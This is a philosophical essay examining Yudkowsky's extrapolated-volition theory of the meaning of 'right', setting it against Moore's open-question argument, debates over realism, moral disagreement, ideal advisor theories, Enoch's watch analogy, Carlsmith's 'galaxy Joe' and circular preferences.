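G. E. Moore argued that no definition of "good" in other terms can be correct. Applied to EV, the argument is that if "good" meant "what my extrapolated volition favors", it would be trivial to ask whether what my extrapolated volition favors is good. But this seems to be a real question, so "good" must mean something else.

Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital entry that the identity doesn't have to be obvious. People start with feelings that certain acts are right but no theory of those feelings, so they may need a long time and many arguments to see what the feelings are tracking. This is a good defense, because a question can feel open simply because you haven't worked out the answer. For example, you can wonder whether 391 is prime, although the meanings of the words already settle that it isn't (it is 17 times 23). But the reply gives no reason to expect that reflection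 would favor EV, and someone who thinks the question would stay open after any amount of it isn't obviously mistaken.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky had answered Moore differently. He compared "Why is happiness good?" to "Why does 4 = 4?" rather than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" On this view, "right" and "that big function" are like two pointers in a program that lead to the same stored item. If you knew enough to write out in full what each stands for, you would get "A=A". Horgan and Timmons describe a similar reply to Moore, that water is H2O although nobody could learn this from the meaning of "water". But "A=A" follows only if "right" refers to the function in the speaker's brain. A follower of Moore would say that you could write out that whole function and still wonder whether the acts it favors are right.

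The 2008 post appeals to facts about the brain, while the later entry appeals to the meaning of a word. The entry contains a similar tension, since Yudkowsky calls rightness "analytically identical" to the result of extrapolation yet labels the theory more synthetic than analytic. In *Moral Kombat*, a defense of theories like Jackson's, Elliott and Isserow treat an analytic truth as one you can know without investigating the world.

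The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different claims. The claim that "right" refers to whatever results from extrapolating the speaker's volition would be analytic. The claim that this result favors happiness over paperclips would be synthetic, because it depends on what is in the speaker's brain. Similarly, your birth weight is by definition what you weighed at birth, but you need a record to find out the number.

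By the usual standard, though, the claim about what "right" refers to makes EV an analytic theory. Jackson's theory is analytic even though nobody knows what mature folk morality will contain. Yudkowsky's other reason for calling EV synthetic is that we lack the computing power to complete the extrapolation, but a calculation doesn't become an empirical question because nobody has finished it. So he can't answer Moore just by pointing to water and H2O. He also has to maintain that his account of what "right" means is correct but hard to see.

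### Realism

Whether EV is a form of realism depends on how much realism requires. Jackson and Pettit require that moral words ascribe properties and that some things have those properties. EV qualifies as long as the extrapolation has a result. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord also uses the word broadly in *Realism Moral* (2014), where he counts as realist the proposal that value is what people would still prefer if they had full information. But Horgan and Timmons also require moral facts to be largely independent of human attitudes. Many philosophers reserve "realism" for views that meet this condition, and EV appears to fail it, because the speaker's attitudes determine which function "right" refers to.

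Yudkowsky can reply that, as in the pill case, imagined changes of attitude don't change what is right. But saying this doesn't make anyone a realist. In *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986), Sayre-McCord observes that realists and anti-realists can both say that the Nazis were bad, and even that they were really bad. To tell the two camps apart, we have to ask what makes such statements true.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the family of views that includes EV, on which something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, the person would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealization. The words "and because" mean that the idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, whereas a realist would say that well-informed people only detect its value.

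Yudkowsky might object to the word "because". His reason for pulling a child off the railroad tracks is that the child will live, not that he approves of it. But on his theory, the child's life counts toward rightness because "right" refers to a function that counts it, and the word refers to that function because of what is in the speaker's mind. The speaker's attitudes are therefore still part of the explanation. Carlsmith thinks that semantic moves of this kind don't change the basic picture much, even if they let a hedonist truly say that a paperclip maximizer shouldn't make paperclips.

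Carlsmith is right about this. You can make any taste independent of imagined changes by defining a word in terms of your actual attitudes. If "delicious" meant "pleasing to my palate as it actually is", licorice could still be delicious in a world where you hated it, but that would not persuade anyone to be a realist about taste. Vallentyne's comparison with water offers EV some help, since our reactions might point us to a property that exists without them. But water is a single substance whether or not anyone drinks it, while the things included in a moral function, from survival to justice, may have nothing in common except that a certain kind of mind cares about them.

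Yudkowsky concedes much of this in *The Meaning of Right*. He tells readers who hoped for a source of morality outside humanity that he can't give it back to them, and asks why they would want it. If a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, you would still have to decide whether to obey. This argument works against a morality of commands, but a realist who thinks that pain is bad in itself, whatever anyone wants or announces, can agree that you should ignore the light.

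### The paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky admits that EV can't rescue the common belief that a valid moral argument ought to be able to persuade anyone. People who hold this belief think an argument that fails to persuade a listener who has made no mistake must rest on some private or selfish consideration. Yudkowsky calls the belief "moral internalism", though "universal persuasion" is a clearer name.

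His counterexample is Clippy, an imagined agent that reasons without error and wants only more paperclips. If you prove to Clippy that its plan will kill everyone, it will carry on, even though it has not overlooked a fact or a step in the argument. In Yudkowsky's view, Clippy doesn't disagree with you about what is right, because it isn't trying to answer that question. In the 2008 post he makes the general point that there are too many possible kinds of mind for any argument to persuade them all.

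He sees three possible responses:

- Give up universal persuasion, and accept that Clippy's indifference tells us nothing about what is right.
- Keep universal persuasion, and conclude that there are no valid moral arguments.
- Insist that all reasonable minds must agree that paperclips are pointless.

Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments cannot persuade every mind. He calls it self-defeating to conclude that no moral argument is valid, because this conclusion would not change Clippy's behavior either. That objection is weak, since nihilists can make a claim about moral arguments without promising that it would move Clippy. A better objection is that nihilists keep one intuition about morality and give up all the others, including the belief that it is wrong to kill everyone for paperclips.

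Jackson and Pettit discuss a similar choice about the requirement that an act is right only if it has a property you can't believe it has without wanting the act done. If nothing has such a property, they would rather relax the requirement than conclude that nothing is right, just as people relaxed the definition of "atom" after scientists found that atoms can be split. Dropping the requirement of universal persuasion is a reasonable adjustment of the same kind, at least for people who care more about the rest of morality.

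Yudkowsky dismisses the claim that Clippy must be unreasonable as a word game, arguing that nobody could point to a defect in Clippy's code that makes it drop a persuasive argument. He also thinks the claim is dangerous, because it might lead AI developers to expect intelligent machines to behave well by default. But a philosopher who believes in reasons that don't depend on desires can accept everything he says about the code. On that view, Clippy fails to respond to a reason, like a person who doesn't care at all about being in agony next week, and the failure need not be a bug. This philosopher can also share the worry about developers, since unreasonable machines would be just as deadly. Clippy is strong evidence against the prediction that every intelligent mind will come to care about morality, but much weaker evidence against the claim that every mind has reason to care.

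Philosophers usually use "internalism" to mean something else: that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least a little, to do it. Clippy makes no moral judgments, so it has no bearing on this claim. A counterexample would have to be someone who sincerely judges that killing is wrong but feels no reluctance to kill.

Clippy might seem to qualify if it scanned your brain and worked out how your function ranks every act. If a moral judgment is just a belief about how that function ranks acts, Clippy would make true moral judgments and not care. An internalist would reply that Clippy only knows what *you* call wrong, as an atheist can know what a church calls a sin. EV gives this reply some support, because when Clippy said "right", the word would presumably refer to Clippy's function, if it referred to anything.

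For human speakers, EV also connects rightness to motivation, since what is right is what the speaker would want after learning and reflecting more. Carlsmith counts this sort of connection among the attractions of idealizing subjectivism. The connection is loose, because you might still want a hamburger after learning that your extrapolated self would refuse to eat cows. But the label "externalist" could easily lead a philosopher to expect no connection at all.

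### Disagreement between speakers

Few people feel they are having a moral argument with Clippy. Horgan and Timmons describe a harder case, a variant of their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. Suppose all humans, after ideal reflection, would settle on a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences. Martians have societies much like ours and use moral words as we do, but ideal reflection would lead them to a theory based on duties. Horgan and Timmons expect that the two species, if they met and learned each other's languages, would translate each other's moral words and argue about what is right.

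Suppose each species' word refers to whatever its own reflection would settle on. A human who says "That is right" and a Martian who answers "That is wrong" could then both be speaking truly, like two people arguing about whether "the national president" is a crook when each has a different country in mind. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it explains away real disagreements by tying a word's meaning too closely to one group or individual. They were writing about Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink, but EV is more open to this charge because it ties "right" to a single person at a single moment. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* adapts the strategy to one person's concepts, as an objection to causal theories of what those concepts mean. EV is not a causal theory, but it faces a similar question about whether you contradict your younger self when you say you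 used to be wrong about revenge.

Horgan and Timmons doubt that even humans would all converge. They cite Hilary Putnam's account of his dispute with Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. According to Putnam, this included spending on public schools, even if poor children would grow up illiterate without them. Putnam and Nozick were both eminent philosophers who had thought hard about the question, and it seems unlikely that more facts and greater consistency would have led them to agree. If their extrapolated selves would still have differed, EV implies that they were answering different questions.

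In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky replies that human minds overlap a good deal. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, all of them will think of giving each person a third. People also share a taste for symmetry, simplicity and rules that apply to everyone. He says that when two people argue about what is right, they are comparing approximations to what each would believe after learning all the facts and thinking for a million years. Those final views might be much closer than their present ones, though he admits that they might not be. If one of the three is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, the others may have to settle the matter by politics, without agreeing on values, but the fair division would still be a third each.

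This reply assumes that people share some starting intuitions, have similar standards for what counts as a good argument, and would therefore reach the same verdict on the question in dispute. That is plausible for the pie and for many quarrels that depend on facts, but much less certain for the conflict between property rights and the schooling of poor children. The reply also doesn't help with the Martians, because Horgan and Timmons grant for the sake of argument that all humans would converge. They object that we would still be disagreeing with the Martians.

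Elliott and Isserow offer a more general defense, which is that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words. In one of their examples, Kano comes from a world where "conscious" means "able to speak". He says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya, from our world, objects. They partly misunderstand each other, but they still disagree about torturing beings that can speak and are also conscious in our sense. Similarly, if Sonya and Kano use "obligatory" in somewhat different senses and argue about giving to charity, they probably also disagree about whether there are especially weighty reasons to give, or whether people ought to give, all things considered.

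This defense is less useful to Yudkowsky. It works if Sonya and Kano share a meaning for words like "reasons" and "ought", so that their further beliefs conflict. But in the Arbital entry he identifies both "should" and "right" with the result of extrapolating the speaker's volition. If Sonya says that people should give, all things considered, and Kano says that they shouldn't, both statements could again be true. Sonya and Kano would still want incompatible things, and Elliott and Isserow note that some philosophers understand moral disagreement as a conflict of attitudes. But you and Clippy also want incompatible things, and Yudkowsky denies that the two of you disagree about what is right. To say that Putnam and Nozick do disagree about what is right, he needs their extrapolated selves to agree about welfare spending.

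## Which idealized self, and why its wants should count

Whether Putnam's and Nozick's extrapolated selves would agree depends on how the extrapolation works, and Yudkowsky leaves important parts of it open. For example, it includes self-control, but he doesn't say which parts of a person should govern the others. A natural rule is to favor the desires that a person wants to have. Carlsmith describes a woman, Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a coworker to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would call losing that desire an improvement, but her wish to be rid of it is also just a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority. The rule can also make people worse. A boy who has learned to despise compassion may wish he felt none, and an extrapolation that followed this wish would make him crueler.

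Yudkowsky also needs a way to tell a valid argument from a stimulus that merely changes a person's mind, and he leaves this to standards that the person would endorse. Carlsmith considers a more definite test, under which an influence fails if it would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything fails, but so does growing fond of your hometown, since you would have grown fond of a different town if you had been raised there.

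Other influences pass the test but still seem suspect. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. The altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before reading it, but would see it as a better vision of life afterward. Under EV, what is right for the altruist may depend on whether the extrapolated self reads the novel.

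### Which moral beliefs to keep

In *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what extrapolation should do with a person's explicit moral theories. Suppose someone believes goodness is whatever God wants, and then concludes there is no God. They could despair, find the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the feelings about right and wrong they had before they adopted the theory. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find the last option the most appealing, because the theory rested on a factual mistake.

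His other case is harder. Alice's libertarian parents brought her up to believe that property can change hands only by consent. One day she realizes that property is made of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She had never relied on a false belief about atoms, so she can keep her theory and apply it to a world of particles. Or she can start again from her feelings about owning and deserving things. Yudkowsky doesn't think it obvious which she would prefer, and he lists three rules that might be reasonable:

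- Keep explicit moral theories unless this takes an enormous stretch.
- Be skeptical of theories that the person reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to keep.
- Extrapolate only the intuitions that came before any theory.

One argument for keeping people's moral theories is that Alice would not feel helped by someone who threw out a cherished principle that contained no factual error. Another is that babies lack much of what people value most, such as the belief that all sapient beings should have rights. People may have reached such beliefs through mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped to create opposition to slavery, so an unbeliever who discarded everything that grew out of theology might lose that opposition too. Against keeping the theories, he argues that people are very bad at building moral systems, and that most explicit moral theories are incoherent,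 evil or both. People often choose principles for how strongly they express support for a favored group.

He concludes that the choice may depend on results that nobody can yet compute. Starting from raw intuitions and adding true facts might produce someone selfish and rather angry, while preserving people's theories might produce a mess of claims about who is going to Hell. He suggests letting one person look at the result and reject it if they recoil in horror. He admits, though, that the ancient Greeks might have used the same veto to make what we see as the wrong choice.

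This is a sensible precaution for someone building a machine, but it doesn't settle what Alice means by "right". The three rules could give her three different functions. If nothing in her present mind favors one rule over the others, EV doesn't determine which function she is asking about.

### Comparing lives

Philosophers had already found similar problems in ideal advisor theories of a person's good. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach was unworkable. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) asked whether four of Sobel's objections also apply to extrapolating one person's volition. Yudkowsky replied to all four.

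The first objection is that there are too many ideal selves. Your outlook changes over the years, so the idealized version of you at 20 may give different advice from the idealized version of you at 60. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their wants against each other. EV avoids part of this problem because it fixes "right" to the speaker at one moment. But even from a single starting point, you might end up with different values if you learned the same facts in a different order.

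Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of you that start at different times and develop along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. Yudkowsky calls this the best model yet offered. He says there can't be too many voices, though the hardware limits how many can be modeled. But different voting rules can produce different winners, so somebody still has to choose the rules.

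Two more objections start from the premises that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can keep you from experiencing another as you otherwise would. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After many kisses, you can't experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. He therefore considers an ideal self that lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. One objection is that suddenly remembering a life from a very different perspective may be so unlike living it that the ideal self would misjudge it. The other is that the process might drive the ideal self insane, and any version of you that could stay sane might be too different from you to set the standard for your good.

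Yudkowsky would drop the amnesia and have his extrapolated self examine abstract models of the possible lives. The models would have to be abstract because a fully detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. He also doubts that living a life always makes you a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the possible lives by his current values, including the value he now places on fulfilling desires he might later acquire.

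The heroin case is a good reason not to defer to whoever has had an experience. But Yudkowsky concedes that rejecting this deference doesn't solve the problem. The extrapolated self must care about your possible future selves without simply adopting their cravings, and he doesn't know how to specify this. He also has no good idea how a process that isn't conscious could judge conscious experiences accurately.

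The fourth objection is that an ideal self might conclude that you would be better off dead. It might see your life the way you would now see the prospect of living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky traces this to people judging outcomes against their current position. They typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an ideal self that still thought this way would see your life as a terrible loss. Such comparisons can lead people into inconsistent choices, and he argues that extrapolation would have to replace them with a consistent ranking of outcomes. An ideal self with such a ranking and an accurate model of you would see how much joy a modest improvement could bring you.

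This is his most complete reply, but it assumes that the comparison is only a distortion. Someone might believe on reflection that a life without certain abilities is not worth living, and removing that belief would change their values.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think the parliament avoids the first three objections but are less sure about the fourth. They add that no member would have lived every life, and if most of the possible lives would drive you insane, a randomly chosen parliament might produce "a vote by the mad". They can tolerate some error because they offer the parliament as a way for an AI to find out what you value, not as a definition of value. EV can't, because if the extrapolation determines what "right" refers to, a mistake in specifying it gives the word the wrong meaning.

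Connie Rosati raised a different objection in 1995, summarized in Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To fully grasp their discomfort, an advisor would have to feel empathy for them. If the woman has no empathy for them, she may not care what this advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor is possible. An advisor who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" would need a very changeable personality, and might therefore have no preference between them.

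Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the options. Rosati might accept a theory on which the advisor knows only everything the person is capable of knowing. The difference between Yudkowsky's two wordings therefore matters, because a self that merely "knew more" could stay close to the actual person, while one that knew all the facts may be a stranger.

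Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, even though a person's ideals may conflict with these. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. Defenders of EV can do the same, but they must then decide whether the ideals or the other motivations should prevail, which is the problem of self-control again.

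### The watch

Even after choosing an ideal self, we need a reason to prefer its wants to those of the actual person. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives the usual answer, which is that otherwise nobody could be mistaken about morality and reflecting on it would be pointless.

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that this answer is not enough, because we could adjust many theories to give the verdicts we want. A theory therefore needs some further reason for the adjustment. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

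Enoch's example is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and charging the battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if things are valuable whether or not anyone wants them, it makes sense to consult calm, well-informed people, since they are more likely to notice what is valuable. But if people's wants are what *make* things valuable, it is unclear why their actual wants are not good enough.

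Sobel answers that the idealization does have an independent fact to get right, which is what the option would be like, not how valuable it is. To test carefully which ice cream you like best, you would cleanse your palate between flavors and vary the order. We can see why these precautions help without knowing your favorite in advance. They give you an accurate impression of each flavor, and your preference among the flavors then settles which is your favorite. Sobel argues that if you want something only because you have a false picture of it, you don't really want the thing as it is. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that she would not get.

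This is a convincing reason to correct ignorance, and it fits the orange juice case well, but it supports the rest of EV less well. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might already know exactly what it would be like, and a better forecast wouldn't settle which of a divided person's desires should have more control. Sobel mentions another possible reason, that fully informed desires are more rational because reason has influenced them as much as it can. That might cover moral arguments too, but he sets it aside.

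His main reply also depends on an accurate forecast being possible. He says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide such a forecast, and he meant his own example of the first kiss to show how hard providing one would be. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Enoch considers the argument that people already treat informed reflection as a guide to value, and replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in values independent of them. But he concedes that his argument is much weaker against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Yudkowsky's advice to rescue "should" is such a proposal, since he keeps our habits of moral reflection while giving up irreducible rightness. He can therefore justify idealization as the revision that preserves most of what people care about.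 This is a reason to adopt EV as a replacement for the ordinary idea, but it isn't evidence that people meant EV all along.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith has been broadly sympathetic to views like EV, but he doubts that an idealized self can have the authority they give it. He points out that a version of him with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and so would be nothing like a well-read Joe Carlsmith. He calls this version "galaxy Joe".

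Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that it is "kind of like happiness", but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether that process would reveal something precious or turn him into an alien.

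Carlsmith thinks human values are too tangled with beliefs and habits of thought for us to simply choose processes that preserve them. This would be easy for an imagined machine with a goal written in one part of its program, since you could increase its knowledge and leave the goal alone. On the view he is discussing, a person's values are whatever the right process produces, so nobody can use those values to pick the process. He considers three other ways to pick it.

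One option is to specify the idealizing process without referring to the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because a fully informed self would have nothing left to learn about the world. But someone who knows all the facts may still not know how to weigh loyalty against fairness, or a simple principle against a strong intuition. The result may also depend on the order in which the person learns the facts.

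Another option is to use the person's actual attitudes toward ways of reflecting. These may conflict too, and telling a divided person to follow their preferred method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the matter by voting under the best one. This option also treats people as infallible about how they should reflect, but they can surely be wrong about that, as someone who agreed to look at the whirling pixels might be.

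The remaining option is to use the attitudes that the person would have after idealization, but this requires first choosing an idealization. We could require that the idealized person approve of the process that produced them, but bad processes can pass this test. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding further checks doesn't settle the choice either. If ten copies of Carlsmith spend a thousand years reviewing each step, he can still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

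Yudkowsky's wording isn't clear about which of the last two options he means. In the Arbital entry, the function includes the conditions that "we would endorse" for telling valid arguments from other influences. If this means what we would endorse now, our current standards are beyond correction. If it means what we would endorse after reflection, the definition already assumes an account of good reflection. The first reading fits better with fixing "right" to the actual mind, and a believer in EV could accept its consequence, since the theory has to start somewhere. But Yudkowsky would then have to admit that people can't be mistaken about their most basic standards of reflection.

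Carlsmith's view is more modest. He thinks you can be mistaken about how to get what you already value, and you can choose to trust various hypothetical selves to different degrees. He often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much smarter than he is. He would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something, but he treats it only as an advisor. If he learned that reflection would turn him into a villain, he could reject that self and the process that led to it. Under EV, he would be wrong to refuse to follow his extrapolated self.

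### Onions, pineapple and mushrooms

Even a well-chosen process might not give a single answer. On the Arbital page about CEV, Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments have found circular preferences like these, which can arise when each pair of options draws attention to a different quality.

No function that gives each topping a score can match these choices, because it would need

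score(onions) > score(pineapple) > score(mushrooms) > score(onions),

and the score for onions can't be greater than itself. The person can also lose money. Suppose they have a mushroom slice and will pay a cent for any swap they prefer. They pay to exchange mushrooms for pineapple, then pineapple for onions, then onions for mushrooms. They now have the slice they started with and are three cents poorer.

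Yudkowsky asks how you could help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. You could offer all three at once and see which they take, or work out which they would enjoy most. You could let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. You could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If their answer depended heavily on how you explained the problem, you could go back to one of the other methods. Refusing them pizza for being inconsistent, or bringing your own favorite topping, would be less helpful.

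This is good advice for a host, who only needs to do something acceptable. But the methods can give different results. The person might take onions when offered all three toppings, enjoy pineapple most, and ask for mushrooms after hearing about circular preferences. The advice doesn't settle which topping their extrapolated volition ranks highest.

This hardly matters for pizza, but someone might also have circular preferences among three ways of sharing out a scarce medicine: saving the most people, treating the sickest first, and holding a lottery. If reasonable ways of extrapolating that person's volition led to different policies, EV would not determine which policy their word "right" refers to.

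One of Yudkowsky's critics concludes that if a typical person's morality failed to cohere when extrapolated, "right" would refer to nothing, although the word should still mean something in such a world. This would follow if the extrapolations agreed on nothing. If they agree on some things, a believer in EV can treat "right" as a vague word, like "bald". Carlsmith notes that some people really are bald, even though baldness has no exact boundary. He also thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If every reasonable idealized version of a person would object to poisoning the guests, then poisoning them is wrong. Where the idealized versions disagree, there may be no fact about what is right, even for one speaker. This doesn't refute EV, but Yudkowsky would have to limit his claim that there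 is a fact of the matter about how right something is.

Yudkowsky is more confident that total failure would be the fault of the method. If an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximizer, he would suspect that its designers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate volition. An engineer should certainly suspect this. But in a theory of meaning, the suspicion raises Enoch's question about the watch, because Yudkowsky is using a belief about the correct answer to test the process that is supposed to make answers correct. He can reply that the belief comes from what people already want, which is where extrapolation starts. But then people's present wants help determine which extrapolation counts, so extrapolation alone can't determine what is right.
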